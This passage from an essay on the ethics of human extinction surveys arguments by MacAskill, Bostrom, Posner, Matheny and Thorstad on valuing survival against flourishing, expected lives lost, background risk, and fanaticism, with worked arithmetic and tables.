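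Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who take over the Earth and decide it would be better without us. He thought a human who sided with them would have missed something, and that it would be fair to ask which side that person was on. Critics reply that people have also appealed to kinship to defend racism. But we can prefer our own family without thinking that strangers matter less in themselves, and attachment to humanity could work the same way.

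Finneron-Burns goes beyond attachment to humanity when she concludes that intelligent life continuing without humans would be no better than nothing continuing. This is hard to believe if the machines would be conscious and happy. A person may grieve for humanity and still be glad that they exist.

Her definition also implies that humanity can end while people remain. In one of her examples, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. In another, "Hell on Earth", every human life is wretched. She says humanity has not survived in either case. It seems clearer to say that humans have survived but lost most of what made their survival valuable. Otherwise, two people who agree about what has happened and how bad it is may seem to disagree about whether there has been an extinction.

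Humans and their successors need not compete for the same resources, though the debate often assumes they must. Shiller writes of the resources of one planet, but the Earth intercepts less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light. Machines that could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth to us, much as Bernal had imagined. In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), Carl Shulman and Bostrom consider digital minds that get far more well-being than we do from the same resources. They point out that reserving 0.01 per cent of all resources for humans would leave a future 99.99 per cent as good for someone who wants the greatest total well-being.

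So even a strict believer in the total view has little reason to insist on human extinction, as long as the successors can leave the Earth. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That’s Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, report Erler's view that effort spent on preventing our extinction would do more good than building digital replacements. They call his view compatible with their own approach, although they began the exchange by exploring what artificial successors might offer.

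### Survival against flourishing

These disputes all concern how good the future will be as well as whether there will be one. In *Introducing Better Futures*, the first of a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill (2025) argues that people who care about the long run have focused too much on whether there will be a future. He separates Surviving, the chance of avoiding a near-term catastrophe that would leave the future with roughly no value, from Flourishing, the value of the future if we do avoid one. These catastrophes include both human extinction and the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

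*The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) sets out a formal model that multiplies humanity's chance of surviving by the value of the future if it does. In MacAskill's illustration, the best feasible future is worth 100 points and extinction is worth 0. If humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and the future would then be worth 10 points, the expected value is 0.8 × 10, or 8 points.

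Eliminating the risk of extinction would raise the expected value to 10 points, a gain of 2. Ensuring that any surviving future was the best feasible one would raise it to 0.8 × 100, or 80 points, a gain of 72. On these figures, the shortfall in quality is 36 times as large a problem as extinction. Raising the value of a surviving future from 10 to 12.5 points would do as much good as eliminating the risk of extinction.

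The result is sensitive to the two estimates. The first three rows of this table come from MacAskill, and the others show the result if survival is less likely or an ordinary good future is closer to the best one.

| Chance of survival | Value of the future if we survive | Points gained by ending extinction risk | Points gained by perfecting quality | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 2 | 72 | 36 |
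| 95% | 5 | 0.25 | 90.25 | 361 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.01 | 98.01 | 9,801 |
| 80% | 80 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 5% | 10 | 9.5 | 4.5 | about 0.5 |

The two problems are equally large when the chance of survival equals the quality of the future as a fraction of the best possible. The gains also depend on each other, because survival is more valuable when the future is better. Ending the risk of extinction adds only 2 points to the starting 8, but it would add 20 if quality were already perfect.

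A surviving future might be worth only 10 points because, as Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia*, a great future is a narrow target. Even a society of great abundance could miss it, for example by mistreating its digital minds or using distant galaxies for things of little value. Part of their case is that the value of a future may be more like a product than a sum. Suppose a civilisation scores 63 per cent on each of five factors. If the factors are multiplied, its future is worth only about 10 per cent of the best possible. If they are averaged, it is worth 63 per cent, and low quality is then only a little more than twice as large a problem as extinction.

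This resembles Yudkowsky's argument about fragile values, but applied to futures that humans control, and it faces a similar doubt. MacAskill says that a future could be wonderful by today's standards and still be a tiny fraction as good as the best feasible one. That is true only if value keeps rising steeply as a civilisation gets better or bigger. Someone who thinks that a world free of poverty, disease and injustice would have achieved most of what matters will reject the figure of 10 points.

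MacAskill thinks the best argument against his position is about tractability, or how much difference extra effort would make. Nobody knows how to produce the best feasible future, whereas a better system for detecting pandemics would clearly reduce one danger. In his 80 per cent case, adding one percentage point to the chance of survival is worth 0.1 points, and adding one point to the quality of the future is worth 0.8. A given budget should therefore go to survival if it can add more than eight times as many points to the chance of survival as to the quality of the future. Because tractability is uncertain, he claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority. He proposes work that includes preventing a small group from seizing power, giving AI good and reflective values, and deciding what rights digital beings should have.

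Another objection is that people who survive can improve the quality of the future later, but no one can correct extinction. MacAskill doubts that later generations will aim at the best future on their own, and he thinks some decisions made this century could last. If he is right, people have a reason to act now, but they could also fix their own mistaken ideals in place. To guard against that, MacAskill recommends aiming for "viatopia" rather than any particular utopia. A viatopia is a society with very little existential risk, many moral views and careful ways of making major decisions.

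He also gives a reason to think survival is worth less than the model implies. A world that narrowly escapes extinction because somebody intervened is probably badly coordinated or poorly governed, so its future is likely to be worse than average. This is plausible for a nuclear war that diplomats barely avert, but much less plausible for an asteroid, which would threaten a well-governed world just as much.

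The model also leaves out duties to people now alive, and MacAskill acknowledges that these duties usually favour work on survival. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 20 per cent risk that everybody dies means 1.64 billion expected deaths. Someone who counts only those deaths would not give up preventing them for the sake of better lives in the distant future. But a person can be neutral about creating happy people and still want whoever exists later to live well. That person would find MacAskill's emphasis on quality more appealing than Sagan's count of missing lives, provided they could answer the non-identity problem, which arises because most attempts to improve the far future also change who will live in it.

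### Futures worse than extinction

In his illustration, MacAskill gives extinction a value of zero and assumes that the average future in which civilisation survives is better than that, but some of those futures might be worse than extinction. In 2016, the researchers David Althaus and Lukas Gloor discussed "s-risks" (suffering risks), in which the suffering would be on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history. A civilisation spread across many star systems could run vast numbers of digital minds. If those minds could suffer and nobody cared, their total suffering might exceed all that animals and people have felt so far.

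Finneron-Burns's "Hell on Earth" is a smaller version of the same problem, and she notes that extinction might then be good because it would end the suffering. Frick values humanity for its own sake, but he also doesn't want it to survive under all conditions. Finneron-Burns quotes him as saying that we have a reason to ensure "not that humanity grimly soldiers on" but that it flourishes.

Even a small chance of such a future can make the expected value of survival negative. Suppose that if humanity survives, it has a 90 per cent chance of a future worth 10 points and a 10 per cent chance of one worth −100. The average is 9 − 10, or −1 point, so every increase in the chance of survival lowers the expected value of the future. If the chance of the terrible future were 5 per cent, the average would be +4.5, and increasing the chance of survival would raise the expected value. No one can estimate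 such probabilities with any confidence, and the choice of −100 assumes that the worst feasible future is only as bad as the best one is good. People who think suffering counts for more than happiness would choose a number below −100. Torres cites the philosopher Simon Knutsson, who calls an empty world the best possible one, though he would not call it good.

Maxipok handles these cases poorly. The rule is to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Endless torment and painless extinction both fail that test, so the rule gives no reason to prefer one to the other. As MacAskill complains, it also gives no reason to prefer a magnificent future to a mediocre one if both pass. Bostrom describes maxipok as an aid to setting priorities and not as an absolute principle, so he could accept exceptions, but they might cover most of what matters.

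A person who fears vast suffering doesn't have to favour extinction. Killing people would be wrong, and preventing the worst futures directly would usually do more good. In the example above, halving the chance of the terrible future would improve the average by 5.5 points, and extinction by only 1.

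## Counting the lives a lost future would have held, 2003–2013

MacAskill was comparing shares of a total, so he could score the best feasible future at 100 points without knowing how large the total was. Sagan had estimated the total at 500 trillion lives, assuming that humanity would stay on Earth and last about as long as a typical successful species. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) asked how many people could live if our descendants settled other stars, and how many of those lives we lose for every second they delay.

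### Ten trillion lives a second

Bostrom took three rough figures. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. A computer the size of a planet, powered by a star, could perform about 10^42 operations per second. A human brain performs 10^17 or fewer. Dividing the computing power of all the stars by the needs of one brain gives the number of simulated people who could be alive at once:

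10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

If each of them lives for a century, every century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^29.

Each of these figures is open to challenge. The number of stars matters only if our descendants can reach them and find them unoccupied. Bostrom stopped at the supercluster partly because the larger the region, the harder it is to be sure that no other civilisation will get there first. The figure of 10^42 comes from an unpublished manuscript by the futurist Robert Bradbury and requires a form of nanotechnology that nobody has built. Dividing by 10^17 assumes that a computer doing the work of a brain has a mind that can enjoy its life. If not, the simulated population is zero. Bostrom also assumed that the lives would be worth living, which he called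 a weak assumption because people commonly think that most lives already are.

For readers who doubt that computers could be conscious, he repeated the calculation with biological humans. If 10^10 of them could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 at a time, and each second of delay would lose more than 10^13 (ten trillion) lives. This version assumes that the average star has room around it for more people than are alive today.

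### Why safety matters more than speed

Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care far more about whether settlement ever happens than about when, even though losing ten trillion potential lives with each second of delay seems like a reason to hurry. Yudkowsky had argued for haste in 2000 by pointing to a far smaller number, 150,000 deaths a day.

Suppose settlement has a probability *p* of happening, would last *T* years, and would produce the same value *v* in each of those years. Its expected value is *p* × *v* × *T*. Now suppose that a delay of *d* years would raise the probability by one percentage point. The delay breaks even when

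(*p* + 0.01) × *v* × (*T* − *d*) = *p* × *v* × *T*

and so *d* = 0.01*T* ÷ (*p* + 0.01). If *T* is a billion years and the probability rises from 99 to 100 per cent, *d* is ten million years. If it rises from 50 to 51 per cent, *d* is nearly twenty million. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom could say that one percentage point was worth a delay of "over 10 million years", whereas any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades.

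The value of each year, *v*, cancels out of the equation, so the choice between safety and speed is the same whether a second of delay forfeits 10^29 lives or ten. Someone who rejects everything Bostrom says about simulated people can therefore still accept his conclusion. The acceptable delay depends on how long the future lasts. If a settled future would last only 1,000 years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth about ten years of delay.

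The result also depends on valuing later lives as much as earlier ones. Bostrom wrote that it could still hold with "some degree" of discounting, but the degree has to be very small. If value shrinks by 3 per cent a year, as economists often assume for money, raising the probability from 99 to 100 per cent justifies a delay of only about four months.

EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* makes the same comparison without counting lives. The universe is roughly ten billion years old, so its resources are probably running down by no more than about one part in ten billion each year. A decade of delay would then waste perhaps a billionth of everything we could achieve. A 0.1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe in that decade would mean an expected loss of a thousandth, a million times as much.

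Neither version shows that going slowly is safer. While people wait, they remain exposed to nuclear war and every other danger of the time, and if those dangers add 0.1 percentage points of risk a year, ten years of waiting uses up the percentage point that the delay was meant to gain. On the total view, Joy and Yudkowsky were right to argue about which path was safer, but the arithmetic can't say which of them had the better answer. (Bostrom thought that someone who counts only existing people would have to balance safety against speed, since those people may die of old age first.)

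According to the EA Forum, writers now often use Bostrom's title phrase, "astronomical waste", for the loss from extinction, though he coined it for the loss from delay. The forum suggests calling the loss from extinction "astronomical stakes" instead.

### From 10^16 lives to 10^52

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom estimated how many future lives a catastrophe might prevent. His smallest estimate counts only biological humans living on Earth. He followed Parfit in supposing that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and assumed that at least a billion people could live on it sustainably. That gives at least 10^9 × 10^9 = 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years.

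Bostrom claimed that, with 10^16 lives at stake, reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Given those inputs, the claim is correct, because a millionth of one percentage point is 10^-8, and 10^16 × 10^-8 is 10^8, or a hundred million.

Bostrom's next estimate is 10^34 years of life for biological humans in the part of the universe we could ever reach. It assumes that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years. Each such planet supports 10^18 years of life, which averages to 10^15 years per star, so the total requires about 10^19 stars. He admits that some of these inputs are debatable, but says that changing them by a few factors of ten would make little difference to a number so large.

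The largest of the three, 10^54 years of life, uses simulated minds. Bradbury's 10^42 operations a second could run 10^25 brains around each star. If stars last for five billion years on average, that comes to 5 × 10^34 years of life per star, and multiplying by the same number of stars gives roughly 10^54. (The paper also expresses this total as 10^71 operations, but at 10^17 operations per second for each brain it should be about 10^78. The slip does not affect the years of life.)

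In lives of a hundred years, the three estimates are:

| Future | Number of lives | Expected lives gained by cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Humans who stay on Earth | 10^16 | 10^8 |
| Biological humans across the reachable universe | 10^32 | 10^24 |
| Simulated people across the reachable universe | 10^52 | 10^44 |

The third row led Bostrom to his most extreme claim. Even if the estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, he wrote, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10^20 lives. But his inputs give 10^30 lives, since 1 per cent of 10^52 is 10^50 and the reduction in risk is 10^-20. He understated the result by a factor of ten billion, which suggests that intuition is little help in checking numbers this large.

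Bostrom also argued that saving a billion lives through ordinary charity would probably change the risk of existential catastrophe, perhaps by making societies richer or by speeding up dangerous research. With 10^16 lives at stake, raising or lowering that risk by one in ten million matters as much as saving the billion lives. He thought this indirect effect would almost certainly outweigh the direct one. A charity would therefore need to know whether its work makes extinction more or less likely before it could tell whether it was doing good, and he offered no method for finding out.

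The Earth-only figure rests on cautious assumptions about where people will live and how many there will be, but not about how long humanity will last. At the 1 per cent risk per century that cut Sagan's multiple to a thousand, humanity would last about 10,000 years, and a billion people at a time would add up to 10^11 lives. Reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 1,000 lives instead of a hundred million. Later critics focused much of their case on this assumption about how long humanity will last.

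### Maxipok

In 2003 Bostrom reduced the utilitarian instruction to maximise well-being to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" His similar rule, Maxipok, which he restated in 2013, favours whatever gives the best chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe.

The name plays on maximin, a rule for choosing the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Bostrom argued that maximin leads to absurd choices here because no policy can remove existential risk entirely. For example, a physical process that might destroy us at any moment could have begun in a distant galaxy a billion years ago. Extinction is therefore a possible result of everything we do, and following maximin would mean choosing whatever would be best if extinction were about to happen.

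Suppose a government can spend its budget on either a vaccine programme that cuts the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, or a festival. In the worst case everyone dies under either plan, but with the festival they enjoy themselves first. Maximin therefore recommends the festival. As Bostrom put it, maximin implies that we should all "start partying as if there were no tomorrow". Maxipok recommends the vaccines, because they make extinction less likely.

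He meant maxipok only for people acting "out of an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole", so a mother deciding whether to attend her daughter's wedding need not consult it. It also assumes that the value of lives can be added up, and he noted that theories of this kind have unsolved problems with infinite values and very small probabilities. Within those limits he meant it to be demanding, because he thought unselfish effort was too scarce to spend on projects that do much less good.

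### Posner puts a price on extinction

Bostrom compared numbers of lives, whereas governments usually compare projects in money. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner applied governments' standard tool, cost-benefit analysis, to events that might end humanity. Parson (2007) reports in *The Big One*, a long review of the book, that Posner priced an asteroid strike that killed everyone at $600 trillion. Posner took six billion deaths, doubled the number to allow for future lives, and valued each life at $50,000.

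Since the probabilities were often unknown, Posner used what he called "inverse cost-benefit analysis". He divided what a government spends each year on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the annual probability at which the expected loss would equal the spending. If the real probability is much higher, the government is probably spending too little. The spending and the expected loss have to cover the same period. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006), a later article on tsunamis, Posner insisted that annual costs "must be matched with annual, not total, expected costs".

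The world was spending about $4 million a year on the asteroid threat. Dividing that by $600 trillion gives a probability of one in 150 million a year, which is close to the estimated frequency of impacts by asteroids ten kilometres wide, so the spending looked about right. Posner then considered an asteroid two kilometres wide that would kill 1.5 billion people. He priced this loss at $3 quadrillion, which implies a probability of one in 750 million a year. The estimated probability was about 3,000 times higher, at one in 250,000, so Posner concluded that the world should spend more.

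But these prices make killing a quarter of humanity five times as bad as killing all of it. Posner valued a life at $2 million in the smaller disaster and only $50,000 in the larger one, because he thought people care much less about risks below one in a million. Parson found none of his arguments for this reduction persuasive. It also led to a similar result in a talk reported in Reason magazine, where Posner put the cost of a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, again more than the price of human extinction.

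Parson's more general objection was that the inverse method takes no account of what extra spending would achieve. If nothing can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on it is zero, however terrible the disaster would be. If a cheap measure would remove the risk completely, the right amount may be far below the expected loss.

The method was least reliable for a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. Some physicists had considered whether it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert all the matter it touched, destroying the Earth. Posner assumed that the collider's benefits exceeded its costs by $400 million and that the chance of disaster was one in ten million a year. Over ten years, the expected loss came to about $500 million, so the collider was not worth running. If the chance is instead one in 500 million, the upper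 limit a European team had calculated, the expected loss falls to $10 million and the collider is easily worth running. If each life is also given its usual value, which is 40 to 100 times higher than Posner's, the expected loss rises to at least $400 million and the collider at best breaks even.

Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives would have settled the matter, because even an annual risk of one in 500 million would mean an expected loss of twenty million lives a year. Posner's doubling added only six billion lives for the whole of the future. Parson thought that people could too easily change the numbers to get the answer they wanted, and that such decisions are really about a conflict between prudence and the pursuit of knowledge.

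### Matheny's $2.50 a year

The first careful attempt to combine a long future with a real budget was by Jason Matheny, an American researcher. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, asked what it would cost to save a year of life by defending the Earth against asteroids. His inputs were:

- a system costing $20 billion to find and deflect dangerous asteroids over a century
- a one-in-a-million chance of an extinction-level impact in that century, which the system would halve
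- a future of 1.6 million years without such an impact, based on how long *Homo erectus* survived
- a population of ten billion throughout

The future would contain 1.6 × 10^16 years of life. Multiplying that by one in two million gives eight billion expected years saved, at $2.50 each. American health programmes commonly spend more than $100,000 to save a year of life.

The cost is this low largely because the estimate counts people not yet born. If extinction took an average of 40 years from each of ten billion living people and only those years counted, the same system would cost $100,000 per year of life saved, about the most that many governments would pay. Including future people lowers the cost to $4,000 per year of life, even if humanity would die out in 1,000 years anyway.

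Counting future lives can also reverse the ranking of two projects. The table applies Posner's and Matheny's counts to his two asteroids, on the assumption that the larger one would kill everybody, with Matheny's years converted into 100-year lives.

| | Ten-kilometre asteroid | Two-kilometre asteroid |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 250,000 |
| Expected lives lost per year, on Posner's count | 120 | 6,000 |
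| Expected lives lost per year, on Matheny's count | 1.6 million | 6,000 |

Posner's count makes the smaller asteroid fifty times as serious a threat as the larger one, but Matheny's makes the larger one more than 250 times as serious. Both men accepted that future people matter, so their rankings differ only because they included different numbers of them. Sagan and Parfit had argued that extinction was far worse than other disasters. With Matheny's method, an official could use that claim to choose between two budget items, once someone had estimated what each would cost and how much it would reduce the risk.

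Those estimates can be very rough. Matheny's 50 per cent was an assumption, but AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* reused it to calculate the price of removing each 0.01 per cent of the risk. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, started instead from the roughly $600 million already spent on finding asteroids, and assumed only a 5 per cent chance that early detection would avert the harm. Newberry also thought a large impact might not kill everybody, and put the chance that it would at 1 per cent. With 10^14 future lives on Earth, the cost was about $18,000 per life.

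That is far below the roughly $9 million that governments will pay to save a life, but about five times the $3,500 that Newberry gives for the most effective traditional charities. The asteroid searches would be as cost-effective as those charities if the future held about 500 trillion lives, which is Sagan's estimate. If humanity could spread through the Solar System, Newberry calculated, a dollar would save around 500 million lives.

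Asteroids suit this kind of calculation because researchers can use craters and telescope observations to estimate how often they strike. Bostrom expected the largest risks to come from future technologies such as machine superintelligence, which have no comparable record. He worried that money and research would go instead to minor risks that could be studied with familiar methods. He suggested that the most cost-effective step might be to fund research into which risks were largest and what could reduce them.

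## Objections to the expected-value case, and the replies

Matheny assumed that humanity would survive another 1.6 million years if it avoided an asteroid strike, and Bostrom assumed a billion years. But humanity could survive one disaster and still die out in the next. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that averting one of these disasters is worth far less if the other dangers remain.

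### The danger that remains

Thorstad starts with a simple model that he credits to Toby Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and each century brings the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is then (1 − *r*)ⁿ, and the expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If *r* is 20 per cent, the future is worth 4*v*, or four centuries, even if the Earth could support people for ten million.

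Suppose a programme halves this century's risk, raising the chance of surviving it from 80 to 90 per cent, but has no effect on the risk in later centuries. Survivors would have this century, worth *v*, and then a future worth 4*v*, because they would face the same odds as we do. The programme therefore adds 10 per cent of 5*v*, or 0.5*v*. In general, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk adds *fv*, so even removing all of it adds only *v*.

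Halving a risk of 20 per cent is therefore worth no more than halving a risk of 2 per cent. A cut of one percentage point adds 0.05*v* if the risk is 20 per cent and 0.5*v* if it is 2 per cent, so it is worth less when the risk is greater. People who want more spent on preventing extinction often stress how many dangers humanity faces, but in this model that weakens their case.

*High risk, low reward* also tries more generous assumptions. With a 20 per cent risk per century, halving this century's risk adds 2.5*v* if the second century is worth 2*v*, the third 3*v* and so on. It adds 22.5*v* if those centuries are worth 4*v*, 9*v* and so on. Halving the risk in every century to come, with no growth in value, adds 5*v*. A century of human life is still worth a great deal, and Thorstad accepts that some measures could justify their cost by protecting people now alive. He disputes only the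 claim that such measures have astronomical value.

The result changes completely if the danger is temporary. Let the risk be 20 per cent this century and 0.01 per cent in every later one. Survivors would then have a future worth 9,999*v*, as well as this century. Halving this century's risk gives humanity an extra 10 per cent chance of all that, which is worth 1,000*v* instead of 0.5*v*. This table uses Thorstad's formula to show what halving this century's risk adds if the danger lasts longer or falls less:

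| Centuries at 20% risk, including this one | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10*v* | 100*v* | 1,000*v* |
| 2 | 8*v* | 80*v* | 800*v* |
| 10 | 1.8*v* | 14*v* | 135*v* |
| 20 | 0.6*v* | 1.9*v* | 15*v* |
| 50 | 0.5*v* | 0.5*v* | 0.5*v* |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on improving the odds. The second will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

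### Will the danger pass?

The time of perils is the hypothesis that extinction risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. The name comes from Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many planets acquiring dangerous technology. Some "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive.

The past gives some support to the idea that the present is unusual. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 3,000 centuries, and at a risk of 20 per cent a century, the chance of surviving that long would have been less than one in 10^290. Anyone who puts the risk at 20 per cent now must therefore think that it rose recently. But Thorstad points out that pessimists blame the rise on new technology, and since future technology will be more powerful, they have reason to expect the risk to keep rising.

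Some dangers do end, though. The physicists at Los Alamos had to ask whether a bomb would ignite the air, and after the Trinity test nobody had to ask that again in the same form. If most of the present risk comes from a few transitions like this one, a constant risk per century is the wrong model. Pessimists would still have to show that no new transitions will follow.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares it to an adolescent, and thinks it may become prudent, patient and united as it matures. Thorstad replies that neither explains how such virtues would reduce the risk by enough, since it would have to fall from 20 to 0.01 per cent, a factor of 2,000. For example, if a country with 5 per cent of the world's people united with the rest in a single world state, its government would answer to twenty times as many people, and so would have at most twenty times as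 much reason to prevent extinction.

In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 economic model, extinction risk is proportional to *C*^ε × *H*^−β, where *C* is the output of consumer goods and *H* is the output of safety measures. If ε and β were both 1, doubling consumption would double the risk, and doubling safety output would halve it. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so a well-run society moves workers and research into safety. Aschenbrenner proves that, under certain conditions, the risk first rises and then falls towards zero.

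Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but doubts that it applies to the dangers pessimists fear most. Engineered pathogens and hostile AI come from advances in technology rather than consumption. Safety research can also create danger, since a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could push one towards it. Aschenbrenner's result requires society to divide its resources optimally, and Bostrom had already explained why countries will spend too little on a benefit shared with everyone else.

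Others expect settling space to make humanity safe. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, Thorstad grants that colonies would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at about one in 10,000 this century, and the total risk at one in six. A pathogen or hostile AI that could kill everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars too. Distance might better protect colonies around other stars, but settling them would take millennia, and by then the danger would have lasted long enough to put humanity near the bottom of the table above.

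Thorstad sets aside the argument that a powerful AI might end the danger by managing every other risk. This is a large omission, because many of the pessimists he is answering think AI is the main threat.

Even so, the expected-value case might not need the time of perils to be likely. Chappell, who co-wrote *Population Ethics*, argues that a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. This holds in the model. If you give a 1 per cent probability to the version in which the risk falls to 0.01 per cent after this century, and 99 per cent to the version in which it stays at 20 per cent, halving this century's risk is worth about 10.5*v*, or 21 times as much as under constant risk alone.

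Thorstad replied in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) that nobody is entitled to give the hypothesis a 1 per cent probability without an argument. Its strongest versions require the risk to be 10 to 20 per cent now, to fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and to stay low for a million years or longer. Each condition makes the hypothesis less probable. People can also invent any number of claims about the far future, such as that everybody will have to listen to Christmas carols for ever. These claims can't all be true, so most of them must have tiny probabilities.

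In a comment on the post, Chappell replied that the carols are far less credible than the time of perils, and that Thorstad can't assume his starting probabilities are correct. Chappell is right that calling the evidence inconclusive doesn't make the probability negligible. But his 1 per cent is only an illustration. If the right figure were one in a million, the hypothesis would add only 0.001*v*, and neither of them has a method for establishing which figure is closer to the truth.

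### Cumulative risk and future births

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) makes two further objections. The first is that Bostrom confuses the risk over the whole future with the risk in a particular century. He multiplied 10^16 lives by a one-in-100-million cut in the risk and got 100 million lives. But those lives are spread over ten million centuries. For humanity to have even one chance in 100 million of lasting that long, the risk must average less than about 1.8 in a million per century, which is 100,000 times lower than 20 per cent. Even a tiny cut in the risk over the whole future may therefore require every later generation to be extremely careful.

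This charge is also much weaker if the time of perils is real. Suppose humanity has a 10 per cent chance of lasting a billion years if it survives this century. Then cutting this century's risk by one in ten million raises the chance of a billion-year future by one in 100 million, without anyone having to control what later generations do.

Thorstad shows how much the background risk matters with a programme that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie proposed in 2017. It would cost $250 billion and reduce the risk of a biological extinction by 1 per cent of its existing level. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. In one of their three models, a year of life then costs $18 to $50. Thorstad recalculates the cost after including the total extinction risk from all causes:

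| Total risk per century | Cost per year of life if biological risk falls in every century | Cost if it falls only in this century |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $18–50 | $1,800–5,000 |
| 20% | $7,100–20,000 | $35,000–100,000 |

He estimates that the best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100. By that standard, the programme is good value only if the total risk is low and the benefit lasts. But even at $100,000 per year of life, it would cost no more than the American health programmes that Matheny used for comparison.

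Thorstad also argues that the expected-value case overestimates how many people will live in the future. Bostrom worked from how many people the Earth or the galaxy could support, rather than from how many children people are likely to have, as demographers do. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the world's fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, each generation will be about a fifth smaller than the one before. Even without a catastrophe, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, far fewer than the 500 trillion Sagan had expected.

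Preventing extinction this century would then save far fewer lives, and Thorstad notes that raising the birth rate might do more good on the total view. Wars and famines would also matter more by comparison, because extinction might have only 10 to 100 times their effect on the number of later lives. But this assumes that fertility will stay below replacement for many centuries, which is far from certain. Governments might find effective ways to help people have children, or groups with larger families might come to make up most of the population. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that children often don't share their parents' preference for a large family. Nobody can settle this with a few decades of data, and on the total view even a modest chance of a large population would account for most of the expected lives.

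The speed of population growth matters even if people settle other stars. Christian Tarsney compared spending a million dollars on preventing extinction with spending it on health. He assumed that settlers would start leaving in a thousand years and expand at a tenth of the speed of light. In his model, preventing extinction does more good if the later risk is below 1.34 per cent a century. Thorstad objects that settlers would need time to fill each planet before moving on. If they take a thousand years to advance five light-years, the threshold falls to about 0.145 per cent a century.

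### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic tomorrow to save 10^30 lives. If you think there is one chance in 10^20 that the promise is true, the expected gain is ten billion lives, so you should apparently hand over the wallet. If you think the chance is lower, the stranger can offset that by promising to save more lives. Yudkowsky called this Pascal's mugging in 2007, after Blaise Pascal's argument that the prospect of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

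In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that any certain good, however large, is worth giving up for a tiny chance of a sufficiently greater one. Bostrom's most extreme calculation, which multiplied an enormous number of lives by a tiny reduction in existential risk, comes close to this view. Anyone who accepts that calculation but would refuse to pay a mugger who promises an enormous reward has to explain the difference. One possible explanation is that the probability of the promise being kept should fall at least as fast as the promised reward grows, since anyone can name a larger number.

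Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* shows how hard it is to avoid fanaticism altogether. Suppose you are certain of a good life of 100 years and can exchange it for a 99 per cent chance of a life 1,000 times as long. That seems a good trade. Now repeat it, each time multiplying your chance by 0.99 and the length of the life by 1,000. After 3,000 trades you have less than one chance in ten trillion of an enormously long life, and will almost certainly die at once. This result seems terrible, even though each trade seemed to be an improvement.

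Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "reckless" if it implies that every trade in the series is worth making, and "timid" if it implies that some trade is not, even though that trade offers an enormously greater gain for a very slightly higher risk. The only way to avoid both is to deny that if one option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.

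Timidity has strange consequences. If each extra happy life adds less value as the total grows, the best choice can depend on how many happy people have already lived in distant galaxies. A doctor deciding whether to try a risky treatment would need to know how many there were, though nothing the doctor does could affect them.

A simpler alternative is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Thorstad reports that Condorcet put the threshold at about one in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel at one in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton at 5 × 10^-16. But ignoring small risks can be disastrous if people take enough of them. If a million experiments each carried a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, and governments ignored each risk, humanity would have about a 63 per cent chance of dying out.

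Risk aversion could count against prioritising survival. A cautious person gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and the worst outcome may be a long future of suffering rather than extinction.

### Strong longtermism

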